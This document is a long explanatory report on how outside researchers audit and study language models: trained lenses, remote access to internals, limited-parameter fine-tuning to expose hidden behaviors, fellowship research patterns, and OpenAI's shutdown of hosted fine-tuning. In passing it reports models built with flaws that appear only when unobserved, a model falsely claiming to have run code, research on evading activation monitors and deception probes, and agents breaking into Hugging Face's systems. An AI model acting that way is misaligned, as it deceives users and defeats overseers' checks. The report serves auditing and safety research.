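Some methods need more computing resources as models grow. A trained "lens" translates a layer's activations into the token the model would predict at that point, and the simplest kind needs a square matrix as wide as the layer. Llama 3.3 70B has layers 8,192 activations wide, so its lenses would need 67 million weights per layer, or 5.4 billion for all 80 layers. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, note that earlier trained lenses had covered models of at most 20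 billion weights. They used the same low-rank method as LoRA to cut the number of trainable weights in the lenses by up to 98.4%.

Researchers often chose models much weaker than the best open-weight ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers from a 2024 survey and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. Better models could be downloaded for part of that time, so lack of access to weights doesn't explain the choice. They attributed it partly to the engineering that large models require. Small models are also easier to analyze. Convenience influenced the choice of model in interpretability much as it did in behavioral work, though these figures predate most of the tools in the table.

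### Running experiments on someone else's computers

Llama 3.1 405B fills 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so holding it in memory takes eleven 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps models like this loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes her experiment with the Python package nnsight, which turns it into a list of operations and the points in the model where each belongs. NDIF's server runs the model with those operations inserted and returns only the values she asked to save. To move an experiment from her own machine to NDIF, she adds the setting "remote=True".

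Users of NDIF's service can read and overwrite activations, compute gradients and run training loops. The service is free for researchers, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present it as a response to Bucknall and Trager's call for a research API.

NDIF shows that researchers can experiment on a model's internals without holding its weights, as long as someone who does hold them offers the right interface. NDIF can offer one for Llama because Meta published the weights, but only OpenAI could offer one for GPT-4.1.

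The software is no longer much of an obstacle. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that exposes activations and attention patterns in vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users at once. *OrigaMI* (2026) builds this access into the serving system itself, with little loss of speed. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) steers models of up to 70 billion weights split across several GPUs. NDIF's designers had built their system for a 405-billion-weight model two years earlier, so the paper overstates the difficulty when it claims that work on activations is "effectively not possible" for large models with existing methods.

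Companies still have reasons to refuse access to model internals. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations would let a customer reconstruct part of the model, and they consider designing a safe, flexible interface an open research problem. They suggest that auditors either develop tests on a mock model for the company to run on the real one, or work at the company's offices.

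### Training only a few of the weights

A hosted service could let customers choose which weights to train, giving them more control than ordinary hosted tuning but less than full access to internals. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show how an auditor could use such a service to look for misbehavior that appears only in situations the auditor hasn't thought to test. They expected a model that already has a hidden behavior to need less training to show it everywhere than a model without it.

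The auditor writes blatant examples of the suspected behavior and trains the model on them, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A second model scores how strongly the behavior appears on new prompts. She compares that score with the result of training all of them:

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all).

If the model scores 32 after she trains 5% of the parameters and 50 after she trains all of them, R is 0.64. She then needs a comparison, either a similar model without the behavior or an unrelated behavior in the same model.

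Kane and colleagues built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a flaw that appeared only when the prompt said nobody would review the answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the flawed models from normal ones. When the researchers trained 5% of each model's parameters on 450 examples, every flawed model showed its flaw more than its normal counterpart did. The gap closed when they trained too many parameters, because both models learned the behavior, and when they trained too few, neither did.

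They also tried the method without normal models for comparison, training each flawed model on all five behaviors. It identified the right flaw in four of the five. The exception was laziness (completing only part of a list), which all the models struggled to learn.

The method also worked on a behavior nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. Seven flawed models from another group's collection also stood out from the original Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to their flaws. Kane and colleagues had selected them partly because their flaws were clear, which probably made the test easier.

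The right fraction is hard to know beforehand. Kane and colleagues give a range of 3–25%, while MATS's summary of December 7, 2026, gives 3–15%. For signs of emotional distress in Gemma 3 27B, the paper puts the necessary fraction at 15–25% in one comparison and at 5% in another. An auditor would therefore have to try several fractions, which requires more runs. The experiments took about 541 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,600 at the rental rate assumed earlier.

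Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a flaw, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method works only for a behavior the auditor already suspects, and it doesn't reveal what triggers that behavior.

In this procedure, the auditor trains the model and scores its answers, as in the behavioral experiments on GPT-4o, without reading any activations. The only other requirement is the ability to freeze most of the parameters. Kane and colleagues point out that companies could add this to their tuning services. Some work that currently requires open weights could therefore move to closed models without the provider revealing anything about the models' internals.

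An earlier study suggests that the approach might work with far fewer parameters when the target is a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 random parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning. The result held across model sizes and families.

### How much an auditor needs to see

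Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send prompts can show that a failure exists but cannot rule one out, because there are far too many possible prompts. White-box access, meaning full access to a system's inner workings, lets her search for failures with gradients, test the model separately from the filters around it and look for knowledge that does not normally appear in its outputs. They count fine-tuning as one of the tools of white-box access. By that standard, hosted tuning gave outsiders one of these tools without the others, and they cite the GPT-3.5 service as a partial example.

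In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have. They argue that an output is definitely something the system did, whereas people may dispute what effect the code or training data had. Black-box tests are also cheaper, expose fewer trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the model. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, so their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mainly about where to begin.

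In one contest, auditors with a model's weights and training data found a goal its developers had hidden in it, while a team with only API access did not. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument, though the auditors may have succeeded because of the training data rather than the weights.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's resources separately. In one test, they trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The auditor began with only the text of the answers, then got token probabilities, then activations from the last layer, and finally activations from earlier layers. Adding the last layer's activations mattered most, and adding those from earlier layers helped little more. For kinds of lies missing from the training data, deeper access did not always help, but a larger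 probe did.

Two other tests used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. More data and computing power mattered most for measuring a classifier's bias between two groups, while access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported false outputs. These results favor some access to internals but do not show that more access is always better. They also suggest that a company could make audits for lying much more effective by releasing the activations of a single layer.

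Most outside researchers face a different choice from these auditors. Only black-box access to GPT-4.1 is for sale, so they can study either its behavior or the mechanisms of a weaker model such as Gemma 3 27B. Testing a widely used model is a more direct way to learn what it does, and a good explanation of Gemma may not apply to it. Casper and colleagues' argument is a reason to demand better access to the strongest models, but not necessarily a reason to stop testing their behavior in the meantime.

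Even formal investigators may get less access than they need. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three outsiders who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

The value of studying open-weight models depends partly on whether the results apply to the models people worry about most. No one seems to have tested this directly by identifying a mechanism in a small open model and then looking for it in a frontier model.

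The best indirect evidence comes from attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to optimize prompts against open models, then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. The models must have shared some weakness. But an attack can transfer even if nobody understands the mechanism behind it, so this doesn't show that explanations of open models also apply to closed ones.

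Emergent misalignment offers weaker support. OpenAI controlled it using features in GPT-4o, and outside researchers controlled it using directions they found in open models. But the two groups used different methods, and the directions did not always match even within one model.

Other findings don't carry over even between models of similar size. The distress that Kane and colleagues studied in Gemma 3 27B is absent from Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B. A project on the MATS list from October 2026 tested whether models can deliberately change their own activations, which might let them fool a probe. Of ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion weights, three showed a small but consistent ability to do this. None could lower the score of a deception probe, though one could raise it. These results give little evidence about whether a frontier model could fool a probe.

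Methods developed on open models probably carry over to closed models better than particular findings do. *OrigaMI* cites the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic reports investigating the model's internals before release. Open models are good for developing such techniques, even if someone inside a laboratory has to repeat the study on the closed model.

### Whether tuning drew researchers away

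Interpretability researchers needed model weights before OpenAI offered a good chat model for fine-tuning, and they would have needed them even if it never had. In the 2023 sample, no interpretability paper relied on an API alone. So hosted fine-tuning can't explain why the field uses open-weight models. At most, it could have reduced the number of people working in the field.

The timing gives little support for that. Work on internals grew throughout the years when hosted tuning was most attractive, though it might have grown faster without the competition. Turner and colleagues published their steering method on August 20, 2023, two days before OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo for tuning, and Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder paper followed on September 15. Gemma Scope came out in August 2024, the month OpenAI opened GPT-4o for tuning. The attribution-graph library arrived in May 2025,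 when researchers could tune GPT-4.1. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later described replications and extensions of that work by people from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Some researchers moved toward work that needed more control over weights. Alex Cloud's group had found subliminal learning mainly through OpenAI's service, but he later co-led the limited-parameter project, which that service couldn't have supported. His co-leader, Alexander Turner, was an interpretability researcher who had worked on steering in 2023. Turner took up a fine-tuning method, but he and his colleagues used it on open-weight models, where they could choose the parameters. OpenAI's service was evidently not what attracted him to fine-tuning.

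Researchers have also cut back on interpretability work for reasons unrelated to access. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the company's interpretability team has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders. The team worked at a company that holds the weights of its own frontier models, so it did not need a hosted fine-tuning service. If outsiders lost enthusiasm for autoencoders at about the same time, it may have been for the same scientific reasons.

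Newcomers are the researchers hosted fine-tuning is most likely to have drawn away from interpretability. Someone with four months for a project and no experience running large models could get a result from GPT-4o in a week, and might never have tried interpretability. It isn't possible to tell from publication dates how many people made that choice. The quick start should also have become less of an attraction from 2025, when a newcomer could use a free GPU to trace how Gemma 2 produced an answer.

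## What fellowship programs' records show

Many newcomers enter alignment research through fellowships, where an experienced researcher supervises them for a few months and the program pays for their computing. MATS alone had supported more than 630 people by August 2026. If hosted tuning drew beginners away from interpretability, it probably did so in programs like these.

Three fellowship programs contributed to the best-known fine-tuning results. According to *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and Jan Betley worked on the paper in an Astra Fellowship with Owain Evans. Constellation, a Berkeley organization, runs Astra. MATS lists Daniel Tan as its fellow on the emergent misalignment paper, and Anthropic lists subliminal learning among its own fellows' work.

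### Who proposes the project

For MATS's Winter 2025 cohort, 87 people applied to mentor. They wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, company safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers rated the prospective mentors. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. The mentors then picked their fellows, and the fellows often picked the specific project. MATS calls this process a "chain of trust."

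Mentors often limit a fellow's choice of project. When MATS surveyed its Winter 2023–24 cohort, the most common arrangement was for the mentor to shape the fellow's project, and some mentors assigned a topic or provided a list. Arrangements also varied among the groups that MATS ran in Summer 2026, which it calls streams. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the direction. In another, on AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it is misaligned), the mentor offered several projects but let fellows suggest their own. In a more recent stream, on monitoring AI agents from their outputs alone, MATS has everyone work on the same project.

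One Summer 2026 stream began with a pitch session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations proposed projects. Fellows had about a week to try some of the projects before ranking them. They received their assignments in the second week, and the researcher who had pitched each project became its main mentor.

In Anthropic's own program, mentors similarly pitch ideas, and the fellows choose one and develop it with them over four months. At Astra, the organization that hosts the fellow pitches the ideas, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. Astra's current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

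Mentors have therefore often settled a project's topic and rough method before the fellow arrives. Hosted tuning could still have influenced the choice of project by giving mentors ideas to pitch, or by helping fellows get a quick result from one project while they were deciding.

### What the computing money buys

In its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS sets the stipend at $1,600 a week and commits to paying for computing in the extension that follows the main program. The computing budgets for the main program are in its forum announcements instead. The budget was $12,000 in total for the 12 weeks of Summer 2026, then $8,000 a month for the 10 weeks of Autumn 2026. For the 12 weeks of Winter 2027, it is up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, and Constellation gives up to the same amount.

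The table shows each budget divided by the earlier cost estimates for the nine-model flattery experiment. A month counts as four and a third weeks, and Astra's total is correct only if the allowance covers all six months.

| Program | Length | Computing budget | Experiments on GPT-4.1 | On GPT-4.1 mini | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $12,000 | 8 | 39 | 111 |
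| MATS, Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $18,500 | 12 | 61 | 171 |
| MATS, Winter 2027 (technical) | 12 weeks | Up to $44,300 | 30 | 146 | 410 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $60,000 | 40 | 198 | 555 |
| Astra, 2026–27 | 6 months | Up to $90,000 | 61 | 297 | 833 |

Even the smallest budget covers a complete experiment on GPT-4.1 about every ten days. Most fellows would run out of time to design experiments and interpret the results before they ran out of money. At the rent assumed earlier, the same $12,000 would pay for an eight-GPU machine, enough for full fine-tuning, to run continuously for three weeks. The limited-parameter auditing project, which involved four MATS fellows, used less than a seventh of that GPU time.

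Fellows in 2026 could therefore afford either route for experiments of this size. The Astra fellows behind *Connecting the Dots* had less money and skipped one GPT-4 experiment because of its cost. MATS was also short of funds in Winter 2023–24, when it reimbursed fellows' computing costs and turned away people its mentors would have accepted.

The advantage of hosted tuning is clearer in fellows' schedules than in their budgets. About 27 hours of extra setup would cancel the savings from renting GPUs. That is 6% of a 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week, but two-thirds of the week that fellows in the Anthropic-run stream had for trying out projects. In that week, a project that had a result from GPT-4.1 could look more attractive than one that had no working script.

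However, MATS says that mentors in that stream generally share infrastructure, so a fellow there might start with working scripts for open-weight models.

### How MATS changed its mix of research

MATS has published rough shares for three cohorts, though it did not always count the same thing.

| Cohort | Interpretability | Evaluations and demonstrations | Oversight and control | What MATS counted |
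|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | About 20% (mechanistic only) | About 33% | Not given | Final projects |
| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% | Fellows' research |
| Summer 2024 | 35% | 17% | 27% | Fellows' research, as planned |

MATS reported that a fifth of final projects in Summer 2023 were on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a model computes internally. The closest figure it reported for the following winter is that 37% of fellows' talks featured the subject. The two measures differ, but the gap is large. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo for fine-tuning between the two cohorts, so interpretability grew within MATS just when a pull toward hosted fine-tuning should have begun to reduce it.

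MATS later deliberately cut the number of places for mechanistic interpretability. Its review of the winter cohort called the field "relatively over-represented" and described plans to shift places toward evaluations, control and scalable oversight (research on supervising models that may know more than their supervisors). MATS wanted to support varied research in case some lines failed. It also worried about unintentionally steering the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows at a time and estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers.

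MATS announced the plan before its Summer 2024 cohort began. OpenAI did not open GPT-4o for fine-tuning until that August, so access to the better model cannot have prompted the decision. Fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo had already been available for months and could in principle have played a part, but MATS gave balance among research areas as its reason.

When MATS explained its Summer 2024 plan, interpretability was still the most popular area among both prospective fellows and prospective mentors. For Winter 2025, MATS accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor than of those in evaluations and in oversight and control, which it describes as a deliberate rebalancing. In October 2024 its website listed ten mentors for oversight and control and five for interpretability. MATS had enough applicants to be selective, and could be more so the next summer,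 when 115 people applied to mentor, according to its *Summer 2025*.

This is good evidence that API access was not the only reason interpretability's share fell. MATS turned away people who wanted to supervise interpretability work, and it would have had the same reasons to do so if OpenAI had never sold fine-tuning. The direct effect on the field was modest, however, since nine percentage points of a cohort of 63 is about six people.

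The shares are also a weaker guide to access than they seem, because MATS sorts research by purpose. Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons were both oversight and control mentors in the October 2024 list. In the research MATS links to its Winter 2025 cohort, Jenner co-wrote a paper that trained models to evade monitors reading their activations, and Emmons co-wrote a similar one that examined this kind of evasion inside Gemma 2. OpenAI's service could not have supported either paper. The same page lists a paper on whether models' written reasoning is honest, co-written by the interpretability mentors Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. For that paper, the researchers questioned GPT-4o mini, Claude and other models and read the answers. A shift from interpretability to control could therefore leave the number of people working on model internals largely unchanged.

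### Which models recent projects used

Sorting individual projects by the kind of access they used avoids this problem. As of November 22, 2026, MATS's research page listed 21 entries dated August 2026 or later. We based the counts below on the summaries on that page, so they miss any kind of access that a summary doesn't mention.

Each project is classified by the deepest level of model access that its summary describes. From shallowest to deepest, the levels are prompting a closed model, fine-tuning a closed model, fine-tuning an open-weight model, and reading or editing a model's internals. Adding or removing a trained adapter counts as fine-tuning. A project whose summary doesn't identify its models counts as open-weight if the researchers released the models they trained or used a method that OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't allow.

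| Deepest access | Projects | What they studied |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, prompted | 4 | Exposing reasoning that companies hide; compliance with hiring law; agents' sense of time; whether models notice that a monitor has changed their actions |
| Closed model, tuned | 0 | |
| Open-weight model, tuned | 6 | Limited-parameter audits; rewarding a model for breaking its own rules; models that withhold what they know; leaks of private records; confining bad behavior to removable parameters; moving a learned belief between versions of a model |
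| Internals | 4 | Whether models can control their activations; tools for auditing models; a map of Manhattan inside a small model; protecting refusals from tampering |

Four of the other seven entries (an essay, a paper on terrorism and two studies of power meters) include no experiments on how a language model behaves. The last three do not identify their models clearly enough to classify them. One of these three, on predicting misalignment from training data, covers 17 fine-tuned models, some of which could be closed, so the correct count might be one rather than the zero in the table.

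A stricter reader might also move two of the six tuning projects to internals, because they depend on adding or removing adapters. Two entries have December dates, which is impossible for a page from November, so MATS may have swapped the day and the month. If so, the limited-parameter project dates from July and falls outside the sample.

Ten of the fourteen projects needed a model's weights, and the other four needed only an API and a budget for prompts. Most of the tuning projects judged the trained model mainly by its behavior, as the flattery experiment would. The sample suggests that MATS fellows in 2026 were still fine-tuning models to see how their behavior changed, but on models they could download.

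The sample is small, and MATS chose which projects to highlight. It also comes too late to show what fellows did when hosted tuning was most attractive, because OpenAI had been closing the service since May. The page features five older projects, from 2023 to February 2026, and only the emergent misalignment summary describes tuning a closed model. In two of the others, fellows worked on activations, and in the other two they mainly tested models by prompting them. Five hand-picked projects cannot establish a trend, but they do not suggest that hosted tuning dominated MATS in those years.

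### Deadlines, funders, employers and mentors

A program that lasts ten or twelve weeks might favor quick experiments regardless of what model access companies sell. MATS expects projects on its empirical track to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper, a set of tests or a software tool. In Winter 2023–24, the career obstacle that the most fellows named was their publication record. Those fellows have good reason to prefer experiments they are sure to finish.

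But interpretability accounted for 44% of a cohort that had the same ten weeks for research. Nanda chose his fellows largely by how they did in a two-week research sprint, and his application asked people to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Small models and ready-made tools evidently let beginners make progress quickly without OpenAI's help.

About 75% of MATS fellows continue from the main program into an extension of 6 to 12 months, and extensions account for about 60% of all fellows' time in the program (MATS, 2026). The early deadline still matters, because MATS decides who may continue partly from a blind review of what fellows produced in the first twelve weeks. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months, for problems that it thinks often require years of concentrated work. Fellowships of a few months probably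 did hold back such projects, which could include ambitious work on model internals and large behavioral studies.

Funders have influence both before and after the main program. How many fellows MATS could take in 2023–24 depended partly on how much donors liked that cohort's mentors. After the main program, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, for money to continue, and 30 got it. The advisors who rated mentors for Winter 2025 also included people from grantmaking organizations. None of this shows whether donors preferred behavioral work to interpretability. A commenter on the 2023–24 review thought that funding had been "heavily skewing" toward the kind of research large AI companies can do, but those companies do both behavioral and interpretability work.

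Employers probably drew fellows toward interpretability, at least in 2024. The 2023–24 fellows were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS explained in the discussion that most of the fellows were working on subjects in which those companies had leading teams. Another participant suspected that people also chose those subjects because they wanted jobs at the companies. Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind, replied that the companies were reasonable choices for the 44% of fellows in interpretability, since there were few other places to do such work.

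The link between fellowship and employer is closest at Anthropic, which says more than 35% of past fellows have gone on to full-time jobs there. Fellows therefore have a strong reason to work on what the company values, but they have used a range of methods. The same program, with the same mentors' pitches and four-month calendar, produced research on subliminal learning using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the attribution-graph library for open-weight models, and a study of whether 16 leading models would resort to blackmail in simulated companies.

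Of these rival causes, mentors have the strongest support in the records. They propose most of the projects and select the fellows, and a few of them can change a whole cohort's figures. Nanda had ten of the 63 fellows in Winter 2023–24. If all ten worked on interpretability, they did more than a third of that cohort's interpretability research. Without them, interpretability's share of the cohort would have been about 34%, almost exactly what MATS planned for the next one. Evans had an even clearer effect on fine-tuning research, since he supervised *Connecting the Dots* at Astra and was the last author on the emergent misalignment paper.

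Mentors also change their methods for their own reasons. For Summer 2026, Nanda told applicants to MATS that he now starts from a safety problem and uses whatever tool suits it, which may mean examining a model's internals or just reading and editing its written reasoning. He tries to choose problems that researchers can make progress on with today's models. One project in the sample gives some support for this flexibility. Its researchers built 56 models with hidden flaws and had an AI agent look for the flaws with various tools. According to the summary on MATS's page, tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts. The researchers had full access to these models, so lack of access cannot explain why prompting worked better.

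Some mentors did think about access. In Winter 2023–24 Jessica Rumbelow asked MATS applicants what they could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone, and how their answer would change if they could also see gradients. Discussing the same cohort, Nanda wrote that some alignment research can "only really be done with direct access to frontier models," and that oversight research generally needs such access and a lot of computing power. He was explaining why a fellow might sensibly want a job on a company's safety team, where researchers have much more access than OpenAI sold to customers.

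## What happened when access was restricted and withdrawn

If hosted fine-tuning shaped alignment research, losing it should change what outside researchers study. OpenAI began closing its service in May 2026. By then the service was less useful to researchers than it had been in 2024, because OpenAI screened what they could train and had stopped adding its newest models.

### Screening and aging models

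Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, which gives providers a reason to screen training data and tuned models. OpenAI's screening did not block the insecure-code file used in the best-known experiment on the service. It was more of an obstacle for researchers who needed openly harmful data. *openai now has an rl api which is broadly accessible*, a forum post about OpenAI's reinforcement tuning, warned that the default moderation might hinder some safety research but said OpenAI might agree to remove it. Evans's group got such an exemption through the Researcher Access Program. A student with no track record would probably have found it harder to get one.

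Some fine-tuning jobs failed without an explanation the customer could act on. One GPT-4.1 mini job stopped after three attempts at the safety tests with only an "internal error" message, so the customer could not tell whether the fault was in the data or in OpenAI's system. A researcher in that position can remove examples until the job passes, but then she is testing a milder dataset than the one she designed. There is no count of how many research projects had this problem.

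The age of the tunable models probably mattered more. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and never opened a GPT-5 model to public tuning, though it reportedly let some customers tune one privately. Older models were also being withdrawn from tuning. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on Microsoft's blog by the employee davevoutila, predicted that Microsoft would be the only company offering to tune those two models from April 2026. In May a customer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only the GPT-4.1 models were left for supervised tuning and only o4-mini for reinforcement tuning.

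*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a June paper on defenses against emergent misalignment, still called GPT-4.1 the largest frontier model that the public could tune at OpenAI. GPT-4.1 was 14 months old, and some open-weight models had overtaken it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a September study that tuned both closed and open models, gives rough capability scores for several of them:

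| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 28 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 37 |

By September 2026, researchers could download a model with 27 billion parameters that had a higher general score than GPT-4.1. The usual argument for hosted fine-tuning, that outsiders could not train anything as good on their own, no longer held. However, a general score does not show whether a particular behavior will appear, and training on harmful advice had affected GPT-4.1 far more than Qwen3-32B.

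For some studies, an old model is an advantage. *Self-Modeling Interventions* chose its models mainly so that readers could compare the results with earlier papers, and its standard open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, was older than GPT-4.1. Researchers who want to build on a finding need the original model, even if it is old, so the closure of OpenAI's service is a bigger problem for them than the lack of a tunable GPT-5.

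### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI told customers by email that it was "winding down the fine-tuning API and platform," according to *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum thread that quotes the message. The table combines the steps listed on OpenAI's deprecations page on November 18, 2026, with the October removals listed on its August version.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | New tuning jobs for organizations that had never tuned a model |
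| July 2, 2026 | New jobs for organizations that had not queried a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| January 6, 2027 | New jobs for all remaining customers |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their tuned versions |

In August the page listed no shutdown date for the four models in the last row, and a customer could reasonably have expected to query a tuned GPT-4.1 well into 2027. OpenAI announced the shutdown date on October 14, giving three months' notice. On the same page, it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and it mentions no such concern there. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the last permitted day will be usable for eight days. The shutdown date had not changed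 as of December 4, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

The July rule was hard on small research groups. A business that answers customers with a tuned model queries it every day, but an academic group between projects may go two months without using one. A group that had last run a query before May 3 lost the right to train, though a single cheap query in June would have preserved it.

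OpenAI's wording made it harder to plan research that questioned the same model over several months. OpenAI promised to run tuned models until it "deprecated" the base model, but the August version of its page defined a model as deprecated as soon as OpenAI announced its retirement. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that OpenAI had announced the October removals on April 22, and that the tuned models still worked in October. The two readings therefore differed by half a year. The November version of the page states that tuned models shut down together with their base models.

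OpenAI's reasons were probably commercial. Sawers (2026), writing on a software vendor's blog, connects the closure to newer models that need less tuning, and a customer in the forum thread suspected that OpenAI was short of computing power. A model that follows instructions better may well give a business the house style it wanted without training, but a researcher who wants to know what training does to a model still has to train one.

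### What a shutdown does to replication

The October removals ended access to the tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models behind *Connecting the Dots*. Access to the tuned GPT-4o models from the emergent misalignment paper ends in January, along with access to the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that showed subliminal learning. Customers can't keep copies because they never had the weights.

Other researchers can still run the published code on a different model. If the effect appears there, it is more general than the original experiment could show. If it does not, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the two models differ.

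Researchers also lose the chance to run new experiments on a retired model. In 2026, Dubiński and colleagues could test their reworded prompts on GPT-4.1 and on GPT-4o, the model behind the 2025 conclusion about the educational control, and so check that conclusion directly. A researcher who thinks of another wording in February 2027 will not be able to make the same comparison through OpenAI. The company says developers may in some cases arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team, but it does not guarantee this.

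The problem extends beyond alignment research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers and found that in 41.6% of them the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9% of the mentions, the company had withdrawn the model before the paper came out. Three-quarters of the mentions were of commercial API models, so a large part of that literature depends on models their owners can switch off. A model's retirement does not make a result wrong, and most of these models probably had not been fine-tuned.

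Researchers who keep good records lose less when they lose access to a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) retested every model from an earlier study by the same researchers and found that the study could no longer be run as specified. The researchers had saved 293 raw outputs, so they could still repeat several of the analyses. They also withdrew their finding that two companies' models were inaccessible for structural reasons, because the evidence could not show whether the models or the software around them had failed. With only summary tables, they write, "half this paper would be unfalsifiable." Alignment researchers who tuned GPT-4o can likewise publish every answer their models gave. Others could then apply a new definition of misalignment to those answers, though they could not ask the models new questions.

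GPT-4o's retirement also affects studies that never fine-tuned it. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their models' answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept these rules but replaced GPT-4o with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the researchers ran themselves. If a new judge is five points harsher on alignment, a coherent answer that GPT-4o rated 33 would score 28 and count as misaligned. To compare new misalignment rates with old ones, researchers need both judges' ratings of the same answers, and they have until January 14 to collect GPT-4o's from OpenAI.

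### Tuning without OpenAI

As of February 2026, Microsoft planned to let customers train GPT-4o on its service until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned models until March 31, 2027, according to davevoutila (whose post gives the impossible date of September 31). Tuned GPT-4.1 models were to run for a year after training ends. These plans covered people who were customers by the end of March 2026. Researchers who tuned a model at OpenAI would have to train it again on Microsoft's service, because they don't have its weights. Tuning Gemini or Claude on Google's or Amazon's platforms can't reproduce the GPT-4o experiments, because they are different models.

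Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines, replaces more of what researchers used. The customer writes a training program in Python that runs on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines carries out the heavy computation on open-weight models. At OpenAI the customer submitted a file and waited for the finished model. With Tinker she controls each step, using a few commands that Thinking Machines' *API Reference* and Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* set out:

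- `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses those gradients to update the weights with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of each weight's step according to its recent gradients.
- `sample` gets answers from the model as it stands.
- `save_state` stores a copy from which training can resume.

The researcher in the flattery example would repeat the first two commands for every batch. She could stop after every twentieth batch, sample answers about poems and rashes, and see when the flattery began to spread. OpenAI's end-of-epoch versions were too far apart to show this.

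She could also write her own loss function, which OpenAI did not allow. Suppose she wants the model to flatter people about short stories and otherwise stay as it was. She could minimize

L = L_stories + λD,

where L_stories is the ordinary loss on the story examples, D measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily that movement counts. With λ at zero, this is ordinary supervised tuning. If she raises λ and the model still praises bad stories but judges poems candidly, then flattery about poems was not a necessary part of learning to flatter people about stories. The hosted service let her see that a trait had spread, but it gave her no direct way to test whether the spread was avoidable.

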